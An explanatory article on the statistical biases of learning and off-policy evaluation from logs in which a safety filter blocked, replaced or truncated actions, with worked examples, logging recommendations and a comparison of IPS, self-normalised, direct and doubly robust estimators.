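# Learning from data in which a safety filter blocked risky actions: the biases and what to do about them

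## What a safety filter removes from the data

Many decision-making systems run behind a safety filter, which is a rule, model or person that blocks, replaces or deletes actions that look too risky, either before they take effect or before anyone uses them for learning. For example, a hospital protocol rules out a drug for certain patients, a bank's credit policy turns away certain applicants, and a classifier stops a chatbot halfway through an answer. The people who run these systems use their logs to find out whether another way of deciding would do better. But an action that never took effect has no result to record, and most standard methods for learning from logs assume that every action of interest took effect at least sometimes. These methods usually still produce an estimate when that assumption is false.

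### Policies, values and logs

The simplest setting for the problem goes by the name of contextual bandit: one decision at a time, with the result known straight away. The system has a *context* x, meaning whatever it knows when it decides (a patient's chart, the text of a request). It takes an *action* a and receives a *reward*, a number for how well things turned out. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some chance in it, and π(a | x) is the probability that it takes action a in context x. The *value* of a policy is the average reward it would earn if someone ran it:

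V(π) = average over contexts x of [ Σₐ π(a | x) · r(x, a) ]

where r(x, a) is the mean reward of action a in context x.

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a *target policy* from data that a different policy, the *logging policy*, has already produced (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026, *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*). This avoids running the target policy, which can be slow, expensive or, in medicine, unethical. The paper's example is a streaming service that wants to know how a new recommender would do on its home page but has only the records of the old one. An action's *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy executes it in a given context.

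When a filter can replace the action a system proposes, the logging policy has to include the filter, because the statistics depend on the *executed* action. If an assistant proposes to answer half of all sensitive requests and the filter turns every one of those answers into a refusal, the propensity of answering is zero, not one half. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, follows this rule in tests of software agents that choose among eleven office tools. The log contains the probabilities that hold after a permission check has removed the forbidden calls.

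### The missing outcome

Every log lacks the outcomes of actions that weren't taken, with or without a safety filter. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, described the estimation of treatment effects as "a missing data problem" because a patient who received one treatment has no recorded response to the other. Ordinarily, the results of similar patients who did receive the other treatment can stand in for the missing response.

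When a filter blocks an action in every case of a certain kind, it also removes the similar cases that could have been used to estimate the action's outcome. If the filter replaces the action instead of just stopping it, the log will look complete because each row has a reward, but that reward belongs to the replacement. For example, if the filter substitutes a refusal, a thousand such rows show only the results of refusing.

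The example here and in later sections uses invented numbers. An assistant receives requests, 80% of them routine and 20% sensitive, and either answers or declines each one. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Request | Action | Mean reward | Frequency in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (80% of requests) | Answer | 0.8 | 90% of routine requests |
| Routine | Decline | 0.2 | 10% of routine requests |
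| Sensitive (20% of requests) | Answer | q (unknown) | Never, because of the filter |
| Sensitive | Decline | 0.5 | All sensitive requests |

The operator is considering two new policies. Policy A would answer all routine requests and half of the sensitive ones, picked at random. Policy B would answer all routine requests and decline all sensitive ones. For B the sum is short:

V(B) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.74

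Nobody has ever run B. The logging policy, which turned away a tenth of the routine requests, earned only 0.692. Still, everything B would do appears somewhere in the log, so the log is enough to value it, and off-policy evaluation works as advertised. For A the sum comes out differently:

V(A) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.69 + 0.1q

So A beats B only if q exceeds 0.5, meaning that answering a sensitive request is better on average than declining it. Whether it is better is roughly what anyone would want to know about the filter, and the log contains no evidence about it.

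Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value in just this way, into a part that the data can pin down (here 0.69) and a part that they cannot (here 0.1q). Only a tenth of A's choices fall on the action that the log lacks. That fraction is A's *unsupported share*, and it sounds harmless. But since q could be anything from 0 to 1, A could be worse than B by 0.05 or better by 0.05, and the missing tenth settles the whole comparison. (Reporting such a range instead of a single figure is a respectable way out, with its own methods.)

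### Overlap

The condition that B meets and A does not is called overlap, or positivity in epidemiology. With π for the target policy and π₀ for the logging policy, it reads:

whenever π(a | x) > 0, also π₀(a | x) > 0, for every context x that can occur and every action a.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, define this condition the same way and call it "full support". An action is *unsupported* in any context where its propensity is zero.

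Overlap is required in one direction only. The log must contain the actions a policy would take, but it can also contain others. The example's log includes refusals of routine requests, which neither A nor B would make, and these do no harm. (The introduction to the paper by Khan and colleagues states the condition the wrong way round, but the later formulas are right.) Overlap must also hold within each context. In the example's log, 72% of all requests were answered, so an analyst who did not separate routine from sensitive requests would see plenty of answers and miss the lack of overlap on sensitive ones.

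The condition comes from causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with what an intervention would do. Rosenbaum and Rubin called treatment assignment "strongly ignorable" when two things hold. First, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how they would respond. Second, each person's probability of treatment must lie strictly between 0 and 1. A randomized experiment satisfies both conditions by design, but anyone using data collected without randomization has to argue that they hold.

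The derivation in *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) shows most clearly why the probabilities matter. To find the average outcome if everyone took an action, we estimate the average for each group of similar people using those who actually took it. If nobody in a group could have taken it, there are no outcomes to average, so that group's average is undefined and the derivation can't continue.

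Rosenbaum and Rubin needed both treatments to be possible for everyone because they wanted to estimate the effect of one relative to the other across a whole population. Estimating the value of a single policy requires only that the actions it might take be possible. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, a paper on survival analysis, calls this weaker requirement "generalized positivity". B therefore meets the requirement on a log where answering sensitive requests is impossible.

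Many analysts do not address positivity. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned it and only 20 reported checking for violations.

### Impossible actions and rare ones

An action can be absent from a log because it was impossible or because it was possible but didn't happen, and the log looks the same in both cases. Zivich and colleagues show this with a small table of people sorted by two yes-or-no characteristics. In one of the four resulting groups, all 15 people took the action under study. People in that group may have no choice, or each may have had a 1% chance of not taking the action, and all 15 happened to take it. With a 1% chance, about 86% of samples of 15 people would turn out this way, so the paper's description of such a sample as "unlucky" is a bit strong. Telling the two explanations apart requires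 knowing how people came to take the action, which the table doesn't show.

More data solves only one of the two problems. In the example, a log of a million requests holds 200,000 sensitive ones, all declined. A log ten times as long holds two million, all declined, and q is still unknown. But suppose one sensitive request in a thousand, picked at random, did get an answer. A log of 10,000 requests would then contain two such answers on average, and about one log in seven would contain none and look just like a log from a filter that blocks everything. A log of a million would contain around 200, enough to estimate q with a standard error of at most about 0.035. Zivich and colleagues describe this as the difference between *identifiability* and *estimability*. When the propensity is zero, q is not identifiable even with unlimited data, whereas a small positive propensity makes it identifiable,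 though the sample may be too small to estimate it.

Collecting more data helps less than one might expect, even for rare actions. If the context includes a continuous variable, such as age, there will always be exact values at which nobody took the action, and the analyst must use a model to estimate outcomes there from nearby values. The rarer the action, the more the estimate depends on the model. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a New Zealand study, tried to estimate what would happen if everyone who did not attend services began to. Only 2–3% of non-attenders take up monthly attendance in a given year. Even with six waves of data, 62 background variables and machine learning, the study concluded that its data could not support an answer.

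A model can hide the fact that an action was impossible, because it fills the gap in the data as it would for a rare action. In the table with the 15 people, a simple logistic regression assumes that the two characteristics act separately, so it gives the untaken option a positive probability and the estimate can be calculated. That may be fine if the option went untaken by chance, but if people in the group have no choice, the positive probability is an artefact of the formula. Whether the software raises an error may depend on a tuning parameter. A random forest, a more flexible method, gave figures similar to the regression's when each of its final groups had to contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it could put the probability at zero, and the estimate then failed with a division by zero.

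The line between impossible and rare is not perfectly sharp either. Doctors sometimes give penicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy by mistake, so the probability is not zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural failure, and their formal definition of positivity requires propensities above some small threshold, not just above zero. A filter that fails once in ten million requests belongs in the same class for most purposes. People who work with filtered data have an advantage over most epidemiologists here because somebody wrote the filter, and they can often read its rule.

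### Why the gaps fall where they do

Missing overlap is common and often deliberate. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) attributes much of it to logging policies with hard eligibility rules or safety constraints. The textbook remedy is a logging policy that occasionally tries every action, but Khan and colleagues argue that this can be unethical or prohibitively expensive when some actions are plainly undesirable. A responsible operator therefore wants some actions to have a propensity of zero.

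Sachdeva and colleagues call the resulting gaps "blind spots". Random gaps would mostly reduce precision, because the recorded outcomes would still be a fair sample of all outcomes. But a filter removes the actions that somebody thought worst, so the missing outcomes are likely to differ from the recorded ones, and the log doesn't show by how much. In the example, if q is 0.1, the filter is doing very well. If q is 0.7, the filter loses 0.2 in reward every time it blocks an answer to a sensitive request. The log would be the same in both cases, so an operator can't use it to find out whether the filter is too strict, and there are usually no other data.

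A filter with a risk threshold removes the cases at one end of the risk scale, which makes the gap harder to fill than one with recorded cases on both sides. If a study has no patients aged 70 to 73 but plenty of younger and older ones, cautious interpolation is reasonable. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025), a primer for stroke researchers, passes on that advice and warns that extrapolating beyond the last recorded case is riskier.

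Under current guidelines, for example, patients who reach hospital more than 24 hours after a stroke generally do not get thrombolysis (clot-dissolving drugs), so a stroke registry will have almost no outcomes for late thrombolysis. An analyst can still fit a regression that compares thrombolysis with mechanical clot removal "at the same time since onset" and get an estimated effect. For the late patients, Churilov and colleagues call this "extrapolating into emptiness".

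In lending the filter is the credit decision. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so a strict cutoff score leaves it with no repayment history for anyone below the cutoff, and a default model trained on its books has learned nothing directly about the applicants the cutoff was meant for. (Where loan officers differ in strictness, some of those outcomes do turn up, which helps.)

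A safety filter can stop a language model's answer mid-sentence. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a developer documentation page, classifiers monitor the output of its Claude models as it streams and can intervene when they detect a possible policy breach. The developer then receives a partial response and the stop reason "refusal". The data contain no record of how a user would have rated the complete answer or what they would have done with it. Some of these answers would have been harmless. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page about filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic acknowledges that the filters occasionally block legitimate requests.

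Switching off a filter does not add the missing actions to the old log. As Li writes, "Permission does not imply overlap," because an agent may be allowed to use a tool that the logging policy never chose. When a target policy relies on such a tool, Li's evaluation program reports the policy's full value as not identified, rather than dropping those cases or treating a model's prediction as evidence.

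## Recording what was proposed, what was run and how likely it was

A safety filter gives a blocked action a propensity of zero, and it also changes the propensities of the actions it lets through. How it changes them depends on whether the system must choose again after a block, a refusal replaces the blocked proposal, or somebody later deletes the record. An analyst who assumes the wrong case will misjudge even policies that the log fully covers.

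Let g(a | x) be the probability that the system proposes action a in context x, and F(a | x, a′) the probability that the filter turns a proposal a′ into the executed action a. Then the propensity is

π₀(a | x) = Σ_{a′} g(a′ | x) · F(a | x, a′)

The sum covers every route by which the system could have ended up doing a.

### What each kind of filter does to the propensities

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with hard safety guarantees, and sorts the filters into masking, replacement and projection. To illustrate the difference, suppose the assistant in the running example has a third option, so that it can answer a sensitive request in full, answer in part or decline. Without the filter, it would propose these with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The filter blocks full answers,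 so the total probability of blocked proposals, β, is 0.5. The table omits the context x to save space.

| Filter | Propensity of an allowed action a | Answer in part | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | g(a) / (1 − β) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement by a fixed fallback (declining) | g(a), plus β if a is the fallback | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Replacement by a random allowed action | g(a) + β / number of allowed actions | 0.55 | 0.45 |
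| Projection to the nearest allowed action | g(a), plus g of each blocked action that lies nearest to a | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Full answers have propensity zero in every row, but the propensity of a partial answer ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. This difference affects most corrections because they use the *importance weight*, which is the target policy's probability of an action divided by the action's propensity. If the target policy always gives a partial answer, the weight is 3.3 under the fixed fallback. An analyst who mistakes the fixed fallback for a mask will use 1.7 instead and estimate half the policy's true value.

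**Masking** removes the blocked actions before the system chooses, and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. (Drawing again until an allowed action comes up has the same effect.) There is no blocked proposal to record, so the log should hold the set of allowed actions and the original probabilities. Without the original probabilities, nobody can tell whether the mask removed an action the system would rarely have chosen or its most likely choice.

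**Replacement** lets the system propose anything and then swaps out what fails the check. In the usual construction, described in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a monitor computes a safety score, and a fallback policy takes over if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. If the action that ran was not the fallback, its propensity is just g(a | x). The fallback's propensity is harder to compute, because every proposal the filter would block adds to it. To compute β for the fallback, one has to know what the filter would have done with all the proposals the system might have made, and the log has only the one it did make. This is quick to work out with three options, but a language model has far too many possible answers to list. The practical way is probably to sample a few hundred proposals for the same request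 and count how many the filter blocks, which requires keeping the old filter.

**Projection** is common where actions are quantities, such as a speed or a steering angle. *FAITH* (2026) writes the rule as

executed action = the a that minimises ‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to B(s, a) ≤ 0

where s is the state of the system and B is a function that is positive for inadmissible actions. With a speed limit of 50, proposals of 55, 60 and 70 all become 50. If three proposals in ten exceed the limit, a speed of exactly 50 has a probability of 0.3, while any single speed below it has only a probability density. Krasowski and colleagues draw this as a spike at the edge of the safe set. An analyst who plugs the original policy's density at 50 into the importance weight is therefore using the wrong kind of number.

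The projection rule also fails if no action is admissible, as *FAITH* points out, and the system must still act. In one scheme that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the controller then continues with the plan it made at the previous step. The executed action depends on that earlier plan, so the log must include the plan and record that the backup was in use.

When the filter **refuses** before any text appears, it replaces the assistant's response with a fixed fallback. In the second row of the table, 70% of the logged responses are refusals. The assistant chose to refuse in 20% of all cases, and the filter imposed a refusal in another 50%. If the filter's standard refusal reads differently from the assistant's own, users may rate it differently, so it is safer to log the two as separate actions.

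**Early termination** stops an answer partway. If the filter follows a fixed rule and stops the text after the t-th token (a word or piece of a word), the propensity of the resulting fragment is the probability of writing that opening:

π₀(y₁ … yₜ, then stop | x) = g(y₁ | x) · g(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · g(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

When a safety filter stops an answer partway, every complete answer that begins with the same fragment is logged as that fragment, and each of those complete answers has propensity zero. The log should record the fragment, where it stopped and why, because some training methods also stop answers early to save computation. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to reduce computation in training, notes that each method must specify how to count an incomplete answer. One method it covers, ESPO, treats a stopped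 attempt as a failure and assigns it a reward. If a safety filter stopped the answer, a reward of zero would be an assumption about the rest of the answer, and the log should not present it as a measurement.

### Deleted records

Deletion happens after an action has taken effect, for instance when a team purges conversations before training. If a record with context x and action a survives with probability k(x, a), then among the surviving records with that context, action a has the frequency

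π₀(a | x) · k(x, a) / Σ_{a′} π₀(a′ | x) · k(x, a′)

If the assistant runs without a filter and the team later removes every full answer to a sensitive request, the remaining responses to sensitive requests have frequencies of 0.6 for partial answers and 0.4 for refusals, the same as under masking. But this also removes half of the sensitive requests and their contexts, so sensitive requests appear to make up 11% of all requests instead of the real 20%.

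If the team removes all sensitive conversations from the log, even a policy that never does anything the filter would block becomes hard to evaluate. Policy B, for example, declines every sensitive request and is worth 0.74, but the remaining routine requests give an estimate of 0.8. A count of the deleted records by type of request would restore the 20% share of sensitive requests, but not their rewards.

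Deleting records because of their outcome is worse still. Suppose routine answers earn a reward of 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail, and 80% succeed. If staff delete the records of half the failures, the average reward in the remaining records rises from 0.8 to 0.89. Correct propensities don't fix this, because the chance that a record is kept depends on the reward itself.

*T1* (2026), a system for training agents that work in a computer terminal, requires a record of which parts of the model processed each token. If the record is missing, the run aborts, because dropping the sample would select the batch by whether the recording had worked. Few operators of live services could be that strict, but they can keep a stub for each deleted record.

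### What the log should hold

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that records the context, the action and the action's probability at the moment of decision, then adds the reward later. Those four fields are enough if nothing happens to the action after the system chooses it, but the log needs more fields when a filter can block the action.

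| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Context, as the policy and the filter each saw it at the time | Comparing cases that really were alike |
| Proposed action and its probability | Seeing what the filter blocked and how often |
| Executed action, and whether policy, filter or backup chose it | Attaching the reward to the right action |
| Filter version, fallback included | Rerunning the filter on other possible proposals |
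| Filter score and threshold | Knowing which rule applied, and how close the case was |
| Propensity after filtering | Computing importance weights |
| Stopping point and reason, for interrupted actions | Separating safety stops from length limits and faults |
| Stub for each deleted record, with type of context and reason | Keeping the true mix of contexts |

The worst mistake is probably to log only the proposed action. Suppose the assistant in the original two-option example always proposes to answer sensitive requests. If the log pairs those proposals with the 0.5 that the filter's refusals earn, it will appear to contain thousands of answers to sensitive requests with an average reward of 0.5. The unknown q will appear to be known, policy A will appear to be worth exactly as much as B, and a check for missing actions will find none.

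The reverse mistake, logging only the final action, is common according to Agarwal and colleagues. Editors at the news site MSN sometimes lock an article in place, which can override the algorithm's choice, and typical systems record only the override. If the log pairs the executed action with the probability that it would be proposed, the weights will be wrong. Under the fixed fallback in the table, declining has a propensity of 0.7, but the assistant would propose it with probability 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 instead of 0.7 makes a policy of always declining look 3.5 times as good as it is. A true value of 0.5 becomes 1.75, an error that is easy to notice if the scale ends at 1.

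Recording both the proposed and the executed action takes little effort. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records both in every stored step. The proposal can't be reconstructed afterwards because, as Cao and colleagues note, many different unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action.

Omitting context that the filter used can cause a bias that is harder to notice. Suppose the filter blocks answers to sensitive requests only for accounts with a past violation, half of the sensitive requests come from such accounts, and the log omits the account history. Half of the sensitive requests in the log now have answers, so overlap looks excellent, but all of those answers went to accounts without a violation. If answers earn 0.7 for those accounts and would earn 0.1 for the others, the true q is 0.4, while the log gives 0.7. If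 declining earns 0.5 for every account, policy A appears to be worth 0.76, more than B's 0.74, but its real value is 0.73.

This is *confounding*, in which something outside the log influences both the action and the reward. It breaks the first of Rosenbaum and Rubin's two conditions. Confounding is a further problem besides the lack of overlap, and it also hides that lack. If the log included the account history, an analyst would see that accounts with a violation never got an answer. Logging the filter's score instead would work equally well here, because the filter acts on the score alone.

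The log can also contain information that the filter didn't have. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the filter decides from a compressed encoding of its observations, and two situations that differ in a full record may have the same encoding. Contexts can also change after the decision. At MSN, Agarwal and colleagues found that independent processes could update features such as a user's browsing history, so the data used for learning no longer matched what the algorithm had used.

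Thresholds change too. Say a filter blocks answers with a risk score above 0.3 in May and above 0.5 in June, and the assistant always proposes to answer. A request with a score of 0.4 had no chance of an answer in May and was certain to get one in June. If both months bring equally many such requests and the analyst applies June's rule to all of them, the weights are 1 where they should be 2, and answering seems half as good as it is. The analyst can treat the two months as one mixed logging policy with a propensity of 0.5, but only if May's requests resemble June's. Otherwise the month is itself a confounder. All this requires the threshold in every row. (A known change of threshold can also serve as evidence about the blocked actions.)

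### The sampling mask in language-model training

Developers of large language models have met the same problem in reinforcement learning, in a setting that has little to do with safety. The model writes a batch of answers, a grader scores them, and the training software makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. The model that wrote the batch is the logging policy, and the model under training is the target policy. For each token, the software computes an importance weight, which is the token's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy.

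Many developers sample with a rule called *top-p*, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and p = 0.9, the rule drops the third and rescales the others to 0.667 and 0.333. If the model hasn't changed since sampling, each token's weight (its new probability divided by the probability it was sampled with) should be 1. But if the training software uses the full distribution for the new probability, it gets 0.6 / 0.667 = 0.9 for the first token and 0.3 / 0.333 = 0.9 for the second. Over twenty such tokens, the weights multiply to 0.12 instead of 1.

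DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese AI lab, corrects this with a step called "Keep Sampling Mask" when training its model DeepSeek-V3.2. The software stores which tokens the rule dropped at each position and drops the same ones when it computes the new probabilities. Both policies then have the same set of actions, and the weights in the example return to 1. The mask is used to protect text quality by keeping very unlikely tokens from becoming training targets, but statistically it is the masking filter from the first row of the table.

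The error can be larger with a safety mask than with top-p. For an unchanged policy, the faulty weight equals the share of probability that the mask kept. Top-p always keeps at least p, but a safety mask has no guaranteed minimum. In the example with full and partial answers, the safety mask kept only half the probability, so the faulty weight would be 0.5.

In its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) adopted DeepSeek's fix after finding that training could diverge within a few steps if it kept adjusting the dropped tokens. The fix requires extra work to store and replay the masks. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of training on answers from slightly outdated models, avoids the issue by turning truncation off, so that every token has some chance of being sampled. That works for a text-quality rule, but an operator can rarely turn off a safety filter. A stored mask corrects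 the weights but provides no outcomes for the dropped tokens. If someone later runs the model without truncation, it can produce tokens that this training never tested.

Even the stored probability may be the wrong one. According to its *v1 guide*, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output by default, before adjustments such as temperature (which makes sampling more or less random). Anyone who needs propensities has to set `--logprobs-mode` to processed values. Recomputing the old probabilities in the training software isn't a safe substitute, because the two programs can disagree. *Stale but Stable* identifies the probability recorded during sampling as the correct denominator, provided overlap holds. In one pair of runs, switching to it raised the measured variance of the log weights from 0.00026 to 0.00032, because the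 recomputed probabilities had hidden some of the disagreement.

*Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses that disagreement. Fast software for generating text and precise software for training give slightly different probabilities from the same model, and the relative error can be largest for unlikely tokens. The paper proposes pruning both policies to keep only tokens at least about 1/440,000 as likely as the most likely one. DeepSeek copies one mask to both sides, but here each program computes its own set and rescales the probabilities within it, so the two sets can differ. A token in the sampling set but not the training set gets zero weight, so the sample is wasted. If a token is only in the training set, it has no chance of being sampled, which biases the estimate. The paper argues that this is rare for tokens that matter, which seems right with so low a cutoff. The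 same assumption would be riskier if someone reran a safety filter in a newer version at analysis time, because the two versions could disagree about likely actions.

The experiments are encouraging. On AIME25, a mathematics test, plain training collapsed early, while pruning combined with another correction beat its best score by 26.55%. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than it looks. It limits the change in average reward from pruning to

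R_max · T · (1 − Z_min)

where R_max is the largest reward, T the length of the answer and Z_min the smallest share of probability that pruning keeps in any context. With rewards of 0 or 1 and answers of up to 16,384 tokens, as in the experiments, the limit falls below 1 at full length only if pruning keeps more than 99.99% in the worst context. Li and colleagues say that the share is close to 1 in "nearly all contexts", but the formula depends on the worst one.

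## How blocked actions bias estimates of a new policy's value

When a policy would take blocked actions, each of the usual estimators assigns those actions some value, usually implicitly. In the running example, this value determines whether policy A, which answers half of the sensitive requests, looks better or worse than policy B, which declines them all.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The simplest estimator, *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS), multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight and averages over the n records:

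V̂_IPS = (1/n) · Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

For policy A the calculation goes like this:

| Record | Share of log | Mean reward | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, answered | 0.72 | 0.8 | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 0.64 |
| Routine, declined | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0 / 0.1 = 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive, declined | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.69, so the estimate leaves out the 0.1q that answers to sensitive requests would add.

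Sachdeva and colleagues prove the general result in a few lines. An action turns up in the log with probability π₀ and then gets the weight π/π₀, so π₀ cancels:

average estimate = average over x of [ Σ π₀(a | x) · (π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) · r(x, a) ] = average over x of [ Σ π(a | x) · r(x, a) ]

Both sums cover only the actions with π₀(a | x) > 0, because the others never appear in the log. The policy's true value is the second sum taken over all actions. Subtracting it leaves

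bias = − average over x of [ Σ_{a: π₀(a | x) = 0} π(a | x) · r(x, a) ]

So the bias is the negative of the reward that the target policy would earn, on average, from unsupported actions. This bias does not depend on the size of the log.

A bigger log shrinks the reported uncertainty, which makes the wrong estimate look more reliable. If every reward is 0 or 1, a log of 10,000 requests gives A an estimate of about 0.69 with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.70, but the true value is 0.74 if q is 0.5. Tamano found the same problem in simulations with 1,000 records and five actions, in which the logging policy always took the same action in a chosen fraction of contexts. As that fraction grew, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because the usual standard errors measure only random variation.

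### The position of zero

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) leaves blocked actions out of its sum, which is the same as giving them a reward of zero. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this assigns blocked actions the worst possible reward. But many systems score in penalties, with 0 for no harm and negative numbers for harm, so IPS treats every blocked action as harmless.

To see the effect, lower every reward in the example by 1. Answering a routine request now earns −0.2 and declining a sensitive one −0.5. The estimate for A becomes

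0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.16 − 0.05 = −0.21

Adding the 1 back gives 0.79. The same steps for B give −0.26 and then 0.74, unchanged from before. On the original scale A was 0.05 below B, and now it is 0.05 above, although the requests, answers and users have not changed.

More generally, if an analyst subtracts a constant c from every reward and adds it back at the end, the estimate for A is 0.69 + 0.1c, which amounts to assuming that blocked answers have a reward of c. With full overlap the constant would cancel, so many analysts subtract one (a *baseline*) as a harmless way to reduce variance. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, advise against baselines when overlap fails. They encountered the problem in recommender systems that randomize their settings only within a fixed range, while the policies under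 evaluation put some probability outside it.

Newer advice goes the other way. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, recommend choosing the baseline that minimises the variance, and prove that for large logs this is at least as accurate as the main alternative. However, the proof assumes that the importance weights average 1, and A's weights average 0.9. (The shortfall equals the unsupported share, which makes it useful as a test.) With w for the weight, the paper writes the best baseline in two ways:

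c = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w)

c = (E[w²r] − E[wr]) / (E[w²] − 1)

where E stands for an average over the log. The two are equal when the weights average 1. On A's log, the first gives c = 0.89 and values A at 0.78, while the second gives c = −0.75 and values A at 0.61. Whether A beats B would then depend on which version a programmer happened to use.

### Self-normalised weighting

The main alternative, *self-normalised* IPS, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

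V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

For A this gives 0.69 / 0.9 = 0.767. Giving A's blocked actions a reward of 0.767 produces the same figure, since 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.767 = 0.767. Using this estimator therefore means assuming that A's blocked actions would earn the same average reward as its other actions.

Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, recommend the self-normalized estimator partly because adding a constant to every reward raises the estimate by the same constant, so A gets 0.767 on either scale. They also prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the log grows, but only for a logging policy with full support.

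It is strange to assume that blocked actions are as good as average, because the filter blocked them for looking worse than average. Dividing by the total weight also changes the mix of requests. Sensitive requests have a total weight of 0.1 out of 0.9, so they count for 11% of the estimate instead of 20%. Deleting the sensitive answers from an unfiltered log causes the same distortion.

The estimator can also favour policies that rely more on blocked actions. A policy C that answers every request has a true value of 0.64 + 0.2q and a self-normalised estimate of 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. The estimates for B, A and C are thus 0.74, 0.767 and 0.8, rising with the number of sensitive requests each policy would answer, although the log contains no such answers. Jeunen and colleagues warn that moving a policy off the data raises its estimate because the denominator shrinks. But the numerator shrinks too,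 so the estimate rises only if the choices the policy gives up earned less than its average. I expect this to be common behind a safety filter, which tends to block actions where the remaining options are poor.

### Predicting the missing rewards

Another approach, the *direct method*, fits a regression r̂(x, a) to the logged rewards and averages its predictions over the target policy's choices:

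V̂_DM = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a)

Estimating the target policy's value with a reward regression requires no propensities, and a blocked action gets whatever reward the regression predicts. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) points out that, even with full overlap, the regression is usually fitted without regard to the target policy, so it may be most accurate for actions that the policy would rarely take.

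Suppose the regression is additive, with one effect for the type of request and one for the action. Declining a routine request earns 0.2, answering instead of declining adds 0.6, and a sensitive request adds 0.3. These values match all three observed averages exactly. The regression predicts a reward of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1 for answering a sensitive request, which is above the maximum. A's estimated value is then 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80, but A can't be worth more than 0.79 even if every answer to a sensitive request is perfect.

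An impossible prediction is at least easy to notice. Other regressions fit the same three averages just as well and give plausible predictions:

| Regression | Predicted reward for answering a sensitive request | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that splits on type of request first | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree that splits on action first | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression with additive effects | 0.94 | 0.78 |
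| Linear regression with additive effects | 1.1 | 0.80 |

Testing on held-out records would not help us choose between the models, because those records come from the same three groups. The first tree puts A level with B, while the others put A ahead. This difference comes entirely from how each model extrapolates to a case missing from its training data.

*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta et al., 2021) concludes that old data alone can't remove the bias when a policy relies heavily on unsupported actions, unless the data is enough to learn the reward model of every action. In the paper's setting, each action's reward is a linear function of the context. If the log has enough answered requests to estimate that function for answering, the function also gives the reward for answers the filter blocks. This is sound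 if the relationship stays linear across the filter's threshold, but the log has no answers beyond the threshold to check whether it does.

### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the regression's predictions and uses the logged rewards to correct them:

V̂_DR = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first term is the direct method. The second is the regression's error on each record, weighted as in IPS. With overlap, the estimator is unbiased if either the regression or the propensities are correct, which is why it is called doubly robust. IPS is the special case in which the regression always predicts zero.

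Suppose a regression predicts 0.5 for every answer. The direct method then values A at 0.5. Routine answers actually earn 0.8, so the doubly robust estimator adds their share under A, 0.8, times the prediction error of 0.3. This adds 0.24, for a total of 0.74. Of that total, 0.69 comes from supported actions and is now correct. The other 0.05 is the share of blocked answers, 0.1, times the regression's prediction of 0.5, which the estimator has not corrected.

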